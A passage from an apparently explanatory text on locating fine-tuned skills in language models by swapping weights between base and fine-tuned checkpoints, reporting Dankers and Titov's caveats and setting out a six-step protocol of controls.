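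Dankers and Titov caution that this success doesn't guarantee accuracy in ordinary fine-tuning. Their trial confined the training to whole layers, which suits a method that swaps whole layers. When they let the second kind of training change every layer, most single-layer swaps made the model forget less than 15% of the wrong labels, and complete forgetting required changing 7 to 10 layers. They consider swapping more reliable for showing which layers are not crucial than which are. Redundancy between layers weakens even the conclusion that a layer is not crucial.

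### A protocol of controls

Before swapping weights, the researcher should confirm which checkpoint the fine-tuned model was trained from, hold the prompts and grader constant, and measure the noise. The steps below then address the main alternative explanations.

1. **Swap in both directions.** Revert the part in the fine-tuned model and retain it alone in the base model. Keep paired matrices together in at least one version of each swap.
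2. **Compare with matched random subsets.** Use at least 19 subsets of the same kind, matched for number of weights and layers, and repeat the comparison with subsets matched for size of delta.
3. **Swap part of the way.** Score $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta)$ for several values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A score that rises and then falls suggests that the full change fits badly with the base weights. A sudden jump in accuracy while the loss improves steadily points to a threshold in the score.
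4. **Test an unrelated task.** Choose one on which both parents do about equally well, with the same answer format and similar difficulty, and measure perplexity too. Count the individual answers that change as well as the total.
5. **Use fresh test items.** Choose the part, the direction and the number of weights on one set of questions. Score the final choice once on another set, and report how many hybrids came before it.
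6. **Run a trial with a known location.** Fine-tune the same base model with only a few parts free to change, and check that the procedure finds them. Add a second trial in which several parts learn the skill together, since a method that succeeds when training changes one place may fail when it changes many.
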